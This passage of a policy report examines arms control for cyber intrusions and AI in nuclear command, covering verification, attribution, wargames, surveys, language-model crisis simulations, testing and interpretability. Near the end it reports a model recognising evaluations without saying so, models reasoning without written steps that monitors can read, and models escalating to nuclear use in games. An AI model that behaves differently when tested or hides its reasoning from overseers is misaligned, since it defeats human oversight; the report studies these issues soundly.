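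A government can search its own networks for intruders without anyone's permission, but this may not be enough to make a closed deal possible, because skilled intruders are hard to find and a government that catches one may not want to say so. Coe and Vaynman mention research by Carnegie and Carson on this "disclosure dilemma", in which a state that publishes its evidence of cheating may make future cheating harder to detect. An intruder that learns which of its tools the defender spotted will change them.

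Agreement might be easier to reach on finance than on NC3. Civilian firms run most banks and payment systems, a great deal about them is already public, and financial supervisors in different countries already cooperate. Coe and Vaynman would expect inspections of such sites to expose relatively little. However, a detailed account of how a payment system recovers from an attack would help an attacker, and the units capable of attacking banks may also be those that attack military networks. Monitoring might therefore do little harm to a state's security if it only had to cover the banks, but about as much harm as monitoring NC3 if it had to cover the attackers.

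### Listing what is off limits

American and Chinese experts have jointly examined a pledge not to intrude into core NC3. Such a pledge would require some shared idea of what the core includes. But a government that lists its most important systems tells its rival which ones to target if the pledge breaks down. The rival may also treat any system missing from the list as open to intrusion.

Levite and colleagues acknowledge that a state that kept its list private would have to accept that its rival might enter the listed systems by accident without violating the pledge. A general description, such as "early-warning systems", would avoid naming sites. But the United States and China already use the term NC3 differently, and many of the satellites and power supplies that such a description might cover also serve conventional forces. Each side would have an incentive to interpret the description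 broadly for its own systems and narrowly for its rival's.

### The value of spying

A state that stays out of its rival's NC3 gives up a source of early warning. Levite and colleagues point out that if one country puts its nuclear forces on alert, the other may need very detailed intelligence to tell whether the alert is defensive. Spying could therefore calm a crisis as well as worsen it. Some states may also think that letting a rival discover an intrusion helps deter nuclear use, because the rival will then doubt that its weapons would work. Military planners are especially reluctant to give up such tools because they have to prepare for deterrence to fail.

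The Chinese experts who worked with Levite and colleagues generally welcomed commitments to stay out of NC3. They also doubted that China could attack American systems as effectively as the United States could attack Chinese ones, so China would have been giving up less. Most of the American experts thought such commitments inadvisable or impractical. They expected China to be the one to start a conflict, wanted to keep the ability to limit its missile attacks, and doubted that Beijing would keep its word.

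This is partly a dispute over who bears the burden of providing a shared benefit. *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, credits the economist Thomas Schelling with the underlying idea that both sides gain from cooperating but each wants the best terms for itself. Suppose that in the lower-loss version of the worked example, where each side loses 6.9 from exposure, restraint is worth 10 to China but only 5 to the United States, because Washington would be giving up a more useful tool. China would then sign and the United States would refuse.

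### Slow and unequal attribution

A state cannot punish a violation until it knows who committed it. Levite and colleagues write that even long investigations rarely establish for certain who launched an intrusion, who authorised it and what it was for. If a defender finds 40% of intrusions but traces only half of those to the right country, its effective detection probability is 20%, below the 23% needed to deter cheating in the worked example.

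The two sides may also differ in how well they can detect and trace intrusions. Chinese experts appear to believe strongly that their country is the weaker cyber power, which may make Beijing more anxious about whether it could detect or trace an American intrusion. An agreement that only Washington could police would give Beijing little assurance.

The risk of false accusations makes agreement even harder. In Coe and Vaynman's model, monitoring can miss a violation but never implicates an innocent state. With cyber operations it can, because a third party can disguise itself as China or the United States. Suppose a state that keeps the agreement has a 10% chance of being blamed for someone else's intrusion and losing 20. The expected loss from false blame is 2, so the detection probability needed to deter cheating rises to 8/26, or 31%. Even if the loss from exposure is only 30 times that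 probability, it comes to 9.2, while restraint is now worth only 8, so the deal in the original example is no longer worth making.

### Software that nobody can count

Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit than equally powerful cyber weapons, because warships are large and look nothing like civilian ships. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) develop this idea for technologies with both military and civilian uses, focusing on two properties. The first is how easily an observer can tell the military version from the civilian one. The harder this is, they argue, the more states need either better intelligence or more intrusive inspections. The second is how widely military forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Long-range rockets have only a few uses, but the software skills behind a cyber attack are useful almost everywhere, so an inspector checking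 on them could see a great deal unrelated to the agreement.

Training frontier models is one part of AI development that outsiders can observe, because it takes thousands of advanced chips in a building that needs power and cooling. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a certain amount of computation. Daley thinks this could give useful warning but would not limit capability. A more efficient algorithm gets more from the same chips, and some models gain new abilities from extra computation when people use them, with no new training run. A monitor might also learn how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power and which sites are used for national security work.

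Better technology could make monitoring less revealing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends building AI data centres away from sensitive military sites, so that inspectors see fewer unrelated secrets, and discusses cryptographic methods that could help with verification. It finds that checking every use of a model is difficult. The most promising approach it identifies is to keep the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in a few secure, monitored places. This would help with models that companies keep private, but not with those whose weights anyone can download.

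In the worked example, such methods would reduce the cost of exposure from 60 times the detection probability towards 30. But *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) warns that technologies such as small satellites and AI can also make espionage more effective, so they will not always make arms control easier. Daley describes how this could happen with AI. An analyst could combine harmless-looking compliance reports with power use, satellite images and job advertisements to work out a laboratory's schedule. A state that fears this will share less data, so its rival will become less certain that it is complying and demand more access.

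Governments also have to agree on how much detection is enough, which no instrument can measure. In early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but Daley notes that neither number came from them. Both were political judgements about how much doubt to accept. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests, which were the kind that required intrusive inspections.

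### Who has to move first

Washington and Beijing also disagree about how to begin. According to Levite and colleagues, in 2021 the United States insisted that little could be done until China publicly acknowledged having offensive cyber capabilities or showed it was willing to discuss their use. China described its military cyber forces as defensive. It wanted the United States to acknowledge that American cyber capabilities were superior and that American strategy could threaten China's ability to retaliate.

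Each side demands an admission that the other considers damaging. Some American experts saw China's silence as bad faith and worried that it concealed weak political control, which would leave Chinese operators free to take risks their leaders had not considered. Chinese experts saw requests for information about China's capabilities as another form of spying when they did not trust the intentions of those asking. They have traditionally held that ambiguity about these capabilities helps offset American advantages.

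China and the United States have disagreed about how to build trust. Chinese officials believed that the two countries had to build trust before they could resolve specific disputes, while American officials believed that specific actions, often acts of self-restraint, were the main way to build it. These approaches clashed in a working group on cyber security set up in 2013. China abandoned cooperation through the group after the United States indicted five Chinese military officers, and Chinese researchers cite such actions as evidence that Washington sends mixed signals when it calls for dialogue.

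Coe and Vaynman's theory gives some support to both the American and Chinese positions. An agreement with enough monitoring needs no trust, which supports the American preference for starting with concrete steps. An analysis on the website War on the Rocks also finds that arms control has been possible both when relations were tense and when they were better. But China's objection to revealing its capabilities is a version of the theory's requirement that monitoring must not endanger a state's security, and the weaker side has more to fear from exposure. Where monitoring would reveal too much, as it would in core NC3, the two sides would have to rely more on trust.

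The United States and China have had little practice at this with each other. Yuan (2026), in *China and AI-Military Integration*, contrasts their relationship with the serious exchanges between Washington and Moscow after the Cuban missile crisis. The United States and China developed limited military confidence-building measures between 1998 and 2015, but most of their nuclear dialogue remained unofficial.

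### Why governments wait

Governments seldom limit a technology before anyone has it, even though this might be easier because no military would have to give anything up. *Controlling Tomorrow* (Canfil 2019, working paper revised May 2026) explains this through secrecy. A country that leads in a new technology hides its work so that others cannot copy it. Its rivals hide theirs too, so the leader cannot tell how quickly they are catching up. By the time it finds out, the technology is usually emerging or already in use, and the leader is caught in a competition it cannot win.

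Coe and Vaynman assume that the two sides know everything relevant about each other except whether one is secretly arming. Canfil drops that assumption and lets states learn about their rivals' progress over time. In Canfil's model, early limits appeal only to a leading state that is unusually far-sighted and has reason to think its lead will be short. Canfil's evidence comes from weather weapons, systems for launching weapons from the deep sea, and a set of agreements since 1850 that restricted technologies in advance.

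Daley similarly thinks two rivals in AI might exchange warnings about large training runs if neither expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly. A leader that expects a monopoly has little reason to take part.

Secrecy about AI in nuclear command fits Canfil's account but does not prove it. In an October 2025 commentary published by RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, Mennesson and Harjani found that recent American and Chinese AI policies did not mention the use of AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). They could not tell whether this reflected inattention or a deliberate attempt to preserve an advantage. Either way, neither government could learn from the other's policy how far it had gone in using AI in NC3. Yuan reports that some analysts think Beijing wants as much flexibility as possible in military AI.

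Canfil's 2026 journal article *The Opacity Trap* also examines why states wait to govern emerging technologies. Perry World House (2026) cites it when discussing governments' wish to stay flexible while they are still adopting a technology.

### Rapid change and private developers

Two further obstacles apply especially to AI. The technology may change so fast that any agreement is soon out of date, and the private companies that build the leading models are not parties to agreements between states. Perry World House considers these obstacles real but often overstated.

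On speed, it argues that how fast militaries can absorb AI matters more than how fast AI improves. A military gains little from a new system until it has changed its training, doctrine and routines, which takes years. An agreement reached now could therefore cover capabilities that militaries are still working out how to use. Yuan offers some support, blaming cumbersome purchasing procedures for the Pentagon's failure to make full use of Silicon Valley's expertise. But he thinks China benefits from its policy of fusing military and civilian development, so the two militaries may not be equally slow.

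This reply works better for AI used inside nuclear command than for AI used to attack it. Militaries spend years procuring and testing a new warning system, but a hacking team can use a new model the day it gets access, and a criminal group has no doctrine to revise first. An agreement on what militaries install in NC3 might therefore last, while one that listed dangerous hacking capabilities could be out of date within months.

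Perry World House replies that AI's origins in private companies can help. Companies' standards and testing practices are already partly public, so negotiators could refer to them without asking either government to describe a classified programme. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, this would allow some transparency with little loss of security. But a public standard for testing a model does not show which model a military has installed, or how the military has altered it. Companies also have trade secrets. Daley points out that laboratories, cloud providers and chip manufacturers would have to carry out much of any agreement on AI training, and that each has different secrets and incentives.

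## Experiments with people: wargames and surveys

Researchers who want to know how leaders would react to an intrusion into nuclear command have to simulate the crisis. Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer ran a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams for *Hacking Nuclear Stability*. Other researchers have used smaller games and surveys to study how people respond to a rival's AI, to automated nuclear threats and to advice from a machine.

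### A wargame about hacked nuclear command

Each team of four to six people played the cabinet of "Our State", which was disputing a border territory with a nuclear-armed neighbour, "Other State". In the first scenario, Other State stirs up an uprising in the territory, moves in its forces and says it will hold the territory by any means, including nuclear weapons. In the second, it invades Our State, mobilises its nuclear forces and considers using them first. Teams wrote a plan for each scenario, and players explained their reasons in surveys. The exercise took about three hours.

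The two states were equals except in cyberspace. The researchers randomly assigned each team an exploit, a vulnerability, both or neither. Teams with an exploit learned that they could break into Other State's NC3 and stop it from launching nuclear weapons, while those with a vulnerability learned that Other State could do the same to them. The researchers described the exploit and the vulnerability in almost the same words. Each had a high probability of success and would work for an unknown length of time. The researchers deliberately made the tool more powerful than a real one is likely to be, reasoning that if even this had little effect on behaviour, weaker tools would not matter much either.

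| What the team had | Went on nuclear alert, first scenario | Used its exploit, second scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exploit only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | Had none | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | Had none | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, 81% of teams put their nuclear forces on alert but only 9% used them.

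These results contradict the prediction that a government that fears for its nuclear command will strike before it loses the chance. Teams with only a vulnerability never used nuclear weapons, and in the second scenario they were the least likely to go on alert. Of their players, 60% in the first scenario and 48% in the second said the vulnerability made them more restrained about nuclear use. No team cited fear of a cyber attack in its plan as a reason for using nuclear weapons. This restraint fits a different part of Gartzke and Lindsay's analysis, in which a state that discovers it is weaker than it thought may accept a compromise. The restraint is only partly reassuring, because an intruder can coerce a government that holds back for fear that its weapons won't work.

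Most of the aggressive teams had an exploit. In the second scenario, 43 teams wrote plans that included a campaign against Other State's nuclear forces. Twenty planned a cyber attack on its NC3, 19 combined a cyber attack with other means such as air strikes, and only four left it out. This supports Gartzke and Lindsay's argument that a state will see less need to back down if it thinks it can block its rival's launch orders.

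Players also trusted the exploit more than the briefing justified. Some vulnerable teams planned to patch their flaw even though the briefing said nobody knew how. In the second scenario, just over 30% of teams without an exploit wrote one into their plans anyway.

Many players considered a cyber attack on NC3 less escalatory than other military options because it was covert. But at least one team that faced such an attack authorised lower-level commanders to launch nuclear weapons if anyone successfully attacked its NC3, and planned to tell Other State that it had done this.

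Many vulnerable teams turned to pre-delegation of this kind or to automated launch. Either step makes retaliation more certain, but also raises the risk that weapons will be launched by accident or against the leaders' wishes. Fear of a cyber attack therefore increased the nuclear danger in the game, though not by causing pre-emptive strikes.

In the first scenario, 45% of the teams with only an exploit against their rival's NC3 used it, while teams that were also vulnerable did so about half as often. Mutual vulnerability seems to have restrained them. But in the second scenario, the vulnerable teams used their exploits slightly more than the others. Schneider and colleagues conclude that a norm against attacking NC3 may be difficult to reach. They recommend more resilient networks, which would make attackers less sure of success. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* argues that highly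 centralised networks can encourage deliberate nuclear escalation, while entangled and complex ones make inadvertent escalation more likely.

The players included students, naval officers, Silicon Valley technologists and a former head of state. More than half had at least 15 years of professional experience, but only 16% described themselves as nuclear experts. Americans made up 71% of the players and none were Chinese or Russian, so the game cannot show how Beijing or Moscow would interpret an intrusion. The players were unpaid and lost nothing if their imaginary country was destroyed. The 115 teams were split into four small groups, so 21% of one group is only about six teams.

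The design left out two things that matter in the theory. Each scenario consisted of a single move with no live opponent, so a team that trusted its exploit never saw it fail or provoke retaliation. The vulnerable teams also learned from intelligence reports what Other State could do to them, so they did not have to judge whether an intruder was spying or preparing to attack. The game is evidence against the idea that knowing about a vulnerability leads to pre-emption, but it does not test Acton's argument about misunderstanding.

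### Not knowing how far a rival relies on AI

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes two tabletop exercises held in 2023 with 29 players, who each had at least ten years of national security experience. They played a nuclear-armed state defending an ally against a nuclear-armed rival. One group received an intelligence estimate of how far the rival had built AI into its military and its decision-making. The other knew that the rival had AI systems but not how it used them. The rival's moves followed a script, which ended with conventional strikes on the players' early-warning radars and intelligence satellites.

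The two groups did not differ significantly in how they rated the risk of nuclear escalation, but they responded differently to the final attack. Players who knew about the rival's AI chose limited strikes, while those who did not know about it chose a harsher conventional response, hoping to end the fighting quickly. This suggests that rivals might benefit from telling each other something about where they use AI, and players in the uninformed group said they wanted such an understanding.

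The evidence for this is thin. With 29 players, the game could easily have missed a real difference in perceived nuclear risk. CSIS also made at least six comparisons between the groups and found one significant difference. At the usual 5% threshold, six independent tests would produce at least one false positive 26% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶). Most of the players were probably American, since CSIS says future games should ideally include more people from other countries. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* calls on governments and funders to support more experimental wargames, and notes that an Institute for Security and Technology exercise on AI and nuclear command was not specifically experimental.

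### Threats that a computer would carry out

Some vulnerable teams in the cyber wargame thought that announcing an automated launch system would deter Other State. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) tested whether an aggressor could use the same announcement to coerce an opponent. A threat to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear power is hard to believe because carrying it out could be suicidal. A leader who hands the decision to a computer may be more convincing, because fear of retaliation would not stop a computer from launching.

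The Soviet Union partly automated nuclear retaliation with a system called Dead Hand. If its sensors detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and it had no communications link to the leadership, it would transfer launch authority to an official in a protected bunker.

Schwartz and Horowitz asked British respondents to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. In one version, Putin keeps control of the decision to launch. In the other, an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's early-warning system detects a NATO attack. The table shows how answers to the automated version differed from those to the first.

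| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | Members of Parliament, October 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Respondents | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry out its threat | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No difference (about 39% in both versions) |
| Support for defying the threat | Lower | No significant difference | About 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of a launch by mistake | More than 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

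In the first survey, 20% strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9% for the other version. Most people were not persuaded by the automated threat, however, and between 42% and 47% still supported using force. The second survey's milder wording no longer said that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision, which may be why the effect on support for defiance was weaker.

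The MPs were more willing to back down from the automated threat even though they did not think Russia was any more likely to carry it out. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, or thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters.

If automation makes threats more effective, a government has a reason to avoid promising human control, or to break the promise in a crisis. This incentive would be a serious obstacle to an agreement, but the surveys only partly support its existence. Respondents read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on, but a real government might doubt that it was. They also answered as targets of the threat, so the results do not show whether any leader would give up control over nuclear weapons to gain this advantage. Few MPs would take part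 in such a decision, and none of the respondents risked anything by choosing to defy Russia.

### Taking advice from an AI system

A promise to keep people in charge is only useful if they can tell when an AI system is wrong. Psychologists call trusting a machine too much automation bias, and rejecting its advice even when it is reliable algorithm aversion. Either could be disastrous in a warning centre, where an officer might believe a false alarm or dismiss a correct report that nothing is wrong. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the American warship USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

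Kahn and colleagues ran an experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers. The cadets had up to ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, which was sometimes wrong, from what they believed was either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with 702 people in nine countries who had done the same task in 2022, all of whom were 25 or younger and had attended university.

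On the easier tasks, the cadets followed incorrect AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. A statistical model covering only trials in which the AI was wrong predicted rates of 8.3% and 18.2%. The two groups were almost equally likely to reject correct advice, at 44.4% and 45.1%. The rejection rates are harder to interpret because, as Kahn and colleagues acknowledge, people who keep their answer may distrust the AI or be confident that they are right.

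The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference. Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the cadets' better performance, but they cannot prove it. The cadets knew more about AI and were better at the task from the start, scoring 77% during practice compared with the public's 52%. The statistical model adjusts for both, but it cannot account for every difference between American cadets in 2025 and young people from nine countries in 2022.

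Each cadet earned a bonus worth 0.1% of the course's points for finishing the survey, whether or not the answers were right. None had yet commanded troops in a war or advised a president. Participants could also check the answers to the easier aircraft puzzles by looking at the picture. An officer has no such way to check an AI system's warning that a rival is preparing to attack, which is why Lin thinks AI is poorly suited to judging intent.

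### Would anyone believe it was an accident?

The experiments provide only indirect evidence about whether a rival would accept that an AI agent had entered its nuclear networks by mistake. In Schwartz and Horowitz's surveys, the public thought an automated nuclear system more likely to launch by mistake than one under human control. People who expect such mistakes may be readier to accept that one has happened. But the MPs saw no significant difference, and politicians' views would matter more in a crisis. All the respondents were also estimating the risk in advance, which is easier than judging the cause of an attack that has just happened.

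Other surveys deal with responsibility for errors. Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, varied how much autonomy a military drone had and measured how far Americans blamed its operator for a mistake that killed civilians. *Algorithmic Aversion?* examines whether concerns about accidents and responsibility for them affect public attitudes to autonomous weapons. Respondents in Zwald and colleagues' experiments already know that the deaths were a mistake, whereas a government that finds an AI agent in its command network has to work out for itself whether the intrusion was accidental. The AI models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) did badly at a similar task, interpreting their opponents' accidents in simulated nuclear crises as deliberate, but people may judge differently.

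### Support for rules on military AI

An agreement on military AI would need some support from the officers who would have to work under it. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed students at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, from which the armed forces draw future generals and admirals. In October 2023, each officer read nine descriptions of the US Army using an AI-enabled technology in a large war against an equal opponent, and rated how much they trusted each system. The descriptions varied at random in features such as accuracy, autonomy, casualties and regulation.

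International regulation raised officers' trust in a system by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with no regulation. The highest level of accuracy raised it by a similar amount, 0.11, compared with the lowest. Full autonomy lowered trust by 0.09 compared with sharing control with a person. Average trust was almost identical under international and American regulation, at 0.67 and 0.66. Officers trusted a system about equally whether the other country using it was an adversary or an ally.

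These officers evidently did not see international rules as a reason to distrust a weapon. But the survey did not specify who would write the rules, whether China or Russia would obey them, or what the United States would have to give up. Those issues led most of the American experts working with Levite and colleagues to reject a pledge to stay out of nuclear command. The survey also described a technology used in battle. Lushenko believes that attitudes to it carry over to advice given to national leaders, but he accepts that other scholars may disagree. He adds that a survey cannot reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis.

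Whether public support for limits on autonomous weapons lasts may depend on why people want them. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey in nine countries, separates opposition based on moral principle from opposition that depends on consequences such as civilian deaths, the risk of escalation or what an adversary does. To measure principled opposition, it asks, for example, whether machines should ever make life-and-death decisions without human control. People who object on principle would have reason to support human control even if a rival abandoned it, while those concerned with consequences might change their minds.

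## Tests of AI models: how predictable and explainable they are

A government that promises predictable and explainable AI near nuclear command has to build such a system and then convince a rival that it has done so. Engineers can make AI only partly predictable and explainable, and convincing a rival is harder. Some of the evidence comes from researchers who have had language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, make decisions in simulated nuclear crises.

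### Language models in nuclear crises

In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, run imaginary nations. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) recount in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that all five escalated at first, sometimes suddenly. Peaceful actions were more common than violent ones, but most of the models occasionally chose extreme violence or nuclear weapons. Those models are now several generations old.

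Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested newer models in *AI Arms and Influence*. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear superpowers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides simultaneously chose from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each side publicly announced an intention, then privately chose an action that could differ from it.

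The models used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing badly. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a lesser nuclear step, and a rule that simulated accidents escalated it.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time in games without a deadline and every time in games with one. Its win rate against the other models rose from zero to 75%. In one game it acted with relative restraint for 18 turns, then chose a large nuclear campaign on the 19th, just before time ran out. A test that ended after 18 turns would have made the model look cautious. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines were built into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change. Each pair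 of models played only six games, spread over different scenarios, which is too few to show whether a model would repeat its behaviour.

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios, about half of them on escalation, and varied which country was making the decision. They asked every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers, but recommended threatening to use them in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

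All five runs gave the same answer to only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24% of them, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, so an official who asked once could have received either. The tests used a setting that lets a model's answers vary at random. An operator could make the answers repeatable by turning that variation down, but this would not make them better founded.

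Consistent models were not always restrained. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent on the escalation questions, giving the same answer in all five runs to 72% of them, but it also recommended nuclear use most often. Restraint in a crisis also did not always carry over to other subjects. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended nuclear use, yet it declined to cooperate with arms control agreements more often than five of the other seven models.

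Changing which country was deciding affected the models' answers more than adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the option of a nuclear strike. Across all the models, nuclear threats or use made up 31% of answers when North Korea was deciding and 10% when the United States was. The added sentences changed the rate by at most 8 percentage points. Jensen and colleagues do not call the difference between countries a bias, because some of it may reflect real doctrine. In a sample of answers they read closely, a quarter of those for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

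Language can also affect a model's recommendations. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models as advisers to a nuclear-armed country deciding whether to destroy an opponent that could not retaliate. The study ran each scenario 30 times per model in each of four languages. When the two countries were evenly matched, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended launching in 93% of the English runs and 17% of the Japanese ones. Five of the other models recommended launching in nearly every condition, whatever the language.

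Touchent then took a scenario in which the country was already winning and told Sonnet which language to reason in. Sonnet had launched in 40% of the original English runs. A seemingly harmless instruction to reason only in English raised this to 93%. With the same English prompt but an instruction to reason in Japanese, the rate was 37%.

### What a game reveals about a fielded system

| | Payne's crisis games | Touchent's launch decisions | Jensen and colleagues' policy questions |
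| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models | 3 | 9 | 8 |
| Repetition | 6 games per pair of models | 30 runs per condition | 5 runs per question |
| Did nuclear use help a model win? | Often | Always | There was no winner |
| Nuclear use | 95% of games | 0% to 100% of runs, depending on the model and condition | Under 2% of escalation answers |

The rates differ so much that they cannot all measure a general willingness to use nuclear weapons. The most likely explanation is that the tasks differed. Payne's models were competing to win, and Touchent designed the scenarios so that launching guaranteed victory at no risk. Touchent also presented the decision as a move in a board game, because several models refused to answer direct questions about nuclear use.

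Models gave more cautious answers when asked about real events. In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026), models assessed a conflict involving Iran as it unfolded. They rated a nuclear detonation as highly unlikely and nuclear threats as plausible, though some appeared to overestimate the chance that Iran would formally withdraw from its non-proliferation commitments. Forecasting what a government will do is a different task from advising it, so these findings do not invalidate the game results. They do suggest that a model's moves in a game that rewards winning are a poor guide to how it would assess a real war.

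A system in military use would also differ from the models in these experiments, because the military would add its own instructions, documents and tools. Jensen and colleagues warn that each configuration may behave differently and needs its own tests. They also had no human answers to the same questions, so they cannot say whether officials would have answered more consistently.

The most useful results for someone assessing a fielded system are the changes within each experiment. With the scenario held fixed, Touchent varied the language and Jensen and colleagues varied the country. Both found large shifts that a developer who tested only one version would have missed. These shifts matter even if no state uses a language model in launch decisions because, as Su and colleagues note, the shortage of data on nuclear crises pushes developers of decision-support tools towards language models,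 which learn from general text.

### Testing, and why it weakens in a crisis

The basic way to make a system predictable is to run it many times under the conditions it will face and count the errors. If it makes no errors in n independent tests, the tester can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/n.

Suppose a warning system examines 100 infrared flashes a day, and its owner wants no more than one false alarm in ten years, or one in 365,000 flashes. To be 95% confident of meeting that target, the owner would have to test the system on about 1.1 million flashes without a false alarm. Satellites constantly detect fires, sunlight on clouds and ordinary rocket launches, so an owner could collect enough examples to test the system under peacetime conditions.

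But the calculation assumes that the test flashes resemble those the system will encounter. Nobody has recordings of a nuclear missile attack, so any test of whether the system would miss one has to rely on simulated data, which contain only what the designers thought to include. If the designers made a mistaken assumption, another million simulated attacks based on it would add nothing. A new satellite, a software update or a change in the rival's missiles can also make old test results a poor guide, and Jensen and colleagues limit their findings to the exact model versions they used.

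Stress tests look for failures instead of counting errors in normal use. Testers might cut off half the sensors, insert false data or impose a deadline. They can discover that a failure is possible, but not how often it would happen, because they chose the conditions. If they find no failures, the system may be sound, or they may have missed the conditions that would make it fail. An enemy has every reason to look for those conditions, and may have interfered with the system before the tests began. Su and colleagues warn that corrupted training data could skew a system's output without anyone noticing, because the system is opaque.

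Language models pose an extra problem because they may recognise a test. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found that before its release, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. Good behaviour in an exercise is weaker evidence of how a model will behave in real work if the model treats the two differently.

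An owner can also restrict a system to conditions in which it has passed tests, and hand control to people in all others. This works well for a driverless shuttle on a fixed route but badly for a warning centre in a nuclear crisis, where unusual conditions would trigger the handover when officers had minutes to act and were out of practice at working without the system. The system also has to detect that conditions have changed, and a check for unfamiliar inputs might well have let through the training tape of 1979 because it was realistic.

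### Three ways to explain an output

The simplest technique traces an output to the inputs that produced it. Software hides or alters one part of the input at a time and records how much the output changes. If a missile alert disappears when the software removes one satellite's data, officers know that the alert depends on that satellite and can check it against radar. This method identifies which data the system used, but not whether the data were accurate. In 1979, it would have traced the alarm to the incoming data without revealing that the data came from a tape.

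Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read it. In Touchent's experiment, this reasoning was informative. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning and reasoned in English, it launched in one of the 13 runs where it used moral language and in 11 of the 17 where it did not. Touchent cautions that the model produces its reasoning and its decision together, so the moral language may not have caused the restraint. In Payne's games, however, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that it might be giving too little weight to the risks of escalation, and it threatened a strategic nuclear strike on the same turn.

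Written reasoning may also be getting less useful to people overseeing AI models. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026), who studies the inner workings of AI models at Anthropic, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. When a model needs fewer written steps, overseers have less to read. Lindsey adds that OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

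This is one reason why Anthropic's team is putting more effort into the third technique, which inspects a model's internal activity directly. The team used to aim mainly for a full account of how neural networks work, built up from components that people can understand. Lindsey writes that over the past year it has moved towards work likely to help safety within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting and explaining bad behaviour that a model does not put into words. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already made a similar change, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

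Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' method is an example of the newer work. One copy of a model turns a snapshot of the original's internal activity, a long list of numbers, into a description in ordinary language. Another copy tries to recover the numbers from the description. Training rewards the pair for accurate recovery, on the theory that a description must contain real information if the numbers can be rebuilt from it. But training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful to what the model was doing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their case studies by other means, and found that the descriptions became more informative during training. The method is useful to an investigator with time to compare it with others, but an officer with ten minutes could not safely rely on one description.

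Some researchers are more hopeful that AI models can be fully understood. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread early evidence as showing that networks pack unrelated ideas into the same neurons, and that researchers can now understand most neurons even in very large models. He calls this a working hypothesis. If he is right, owners may eventually be able to explain their systems much better than they can now.

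That would still not satisfy a rival. An analyst needs the model itself to inspect its internal activity, and no military would hand it over. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, also think that interpretability does not yet produce conclusive evidence that all AI experts would accept, and a hostile government's experts would presumably be harder to persuade than most.

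### What rivals could tell each other

Rivals can keep a system and its data secret and still share a good deal about how they check that it works. They could start by comparing terms, as American and Chinese experts have already done in parallel glossaries. If one side calls a system "tested" after a simulation and the other only after a year of live trials, a promise to use only tested systems means little.

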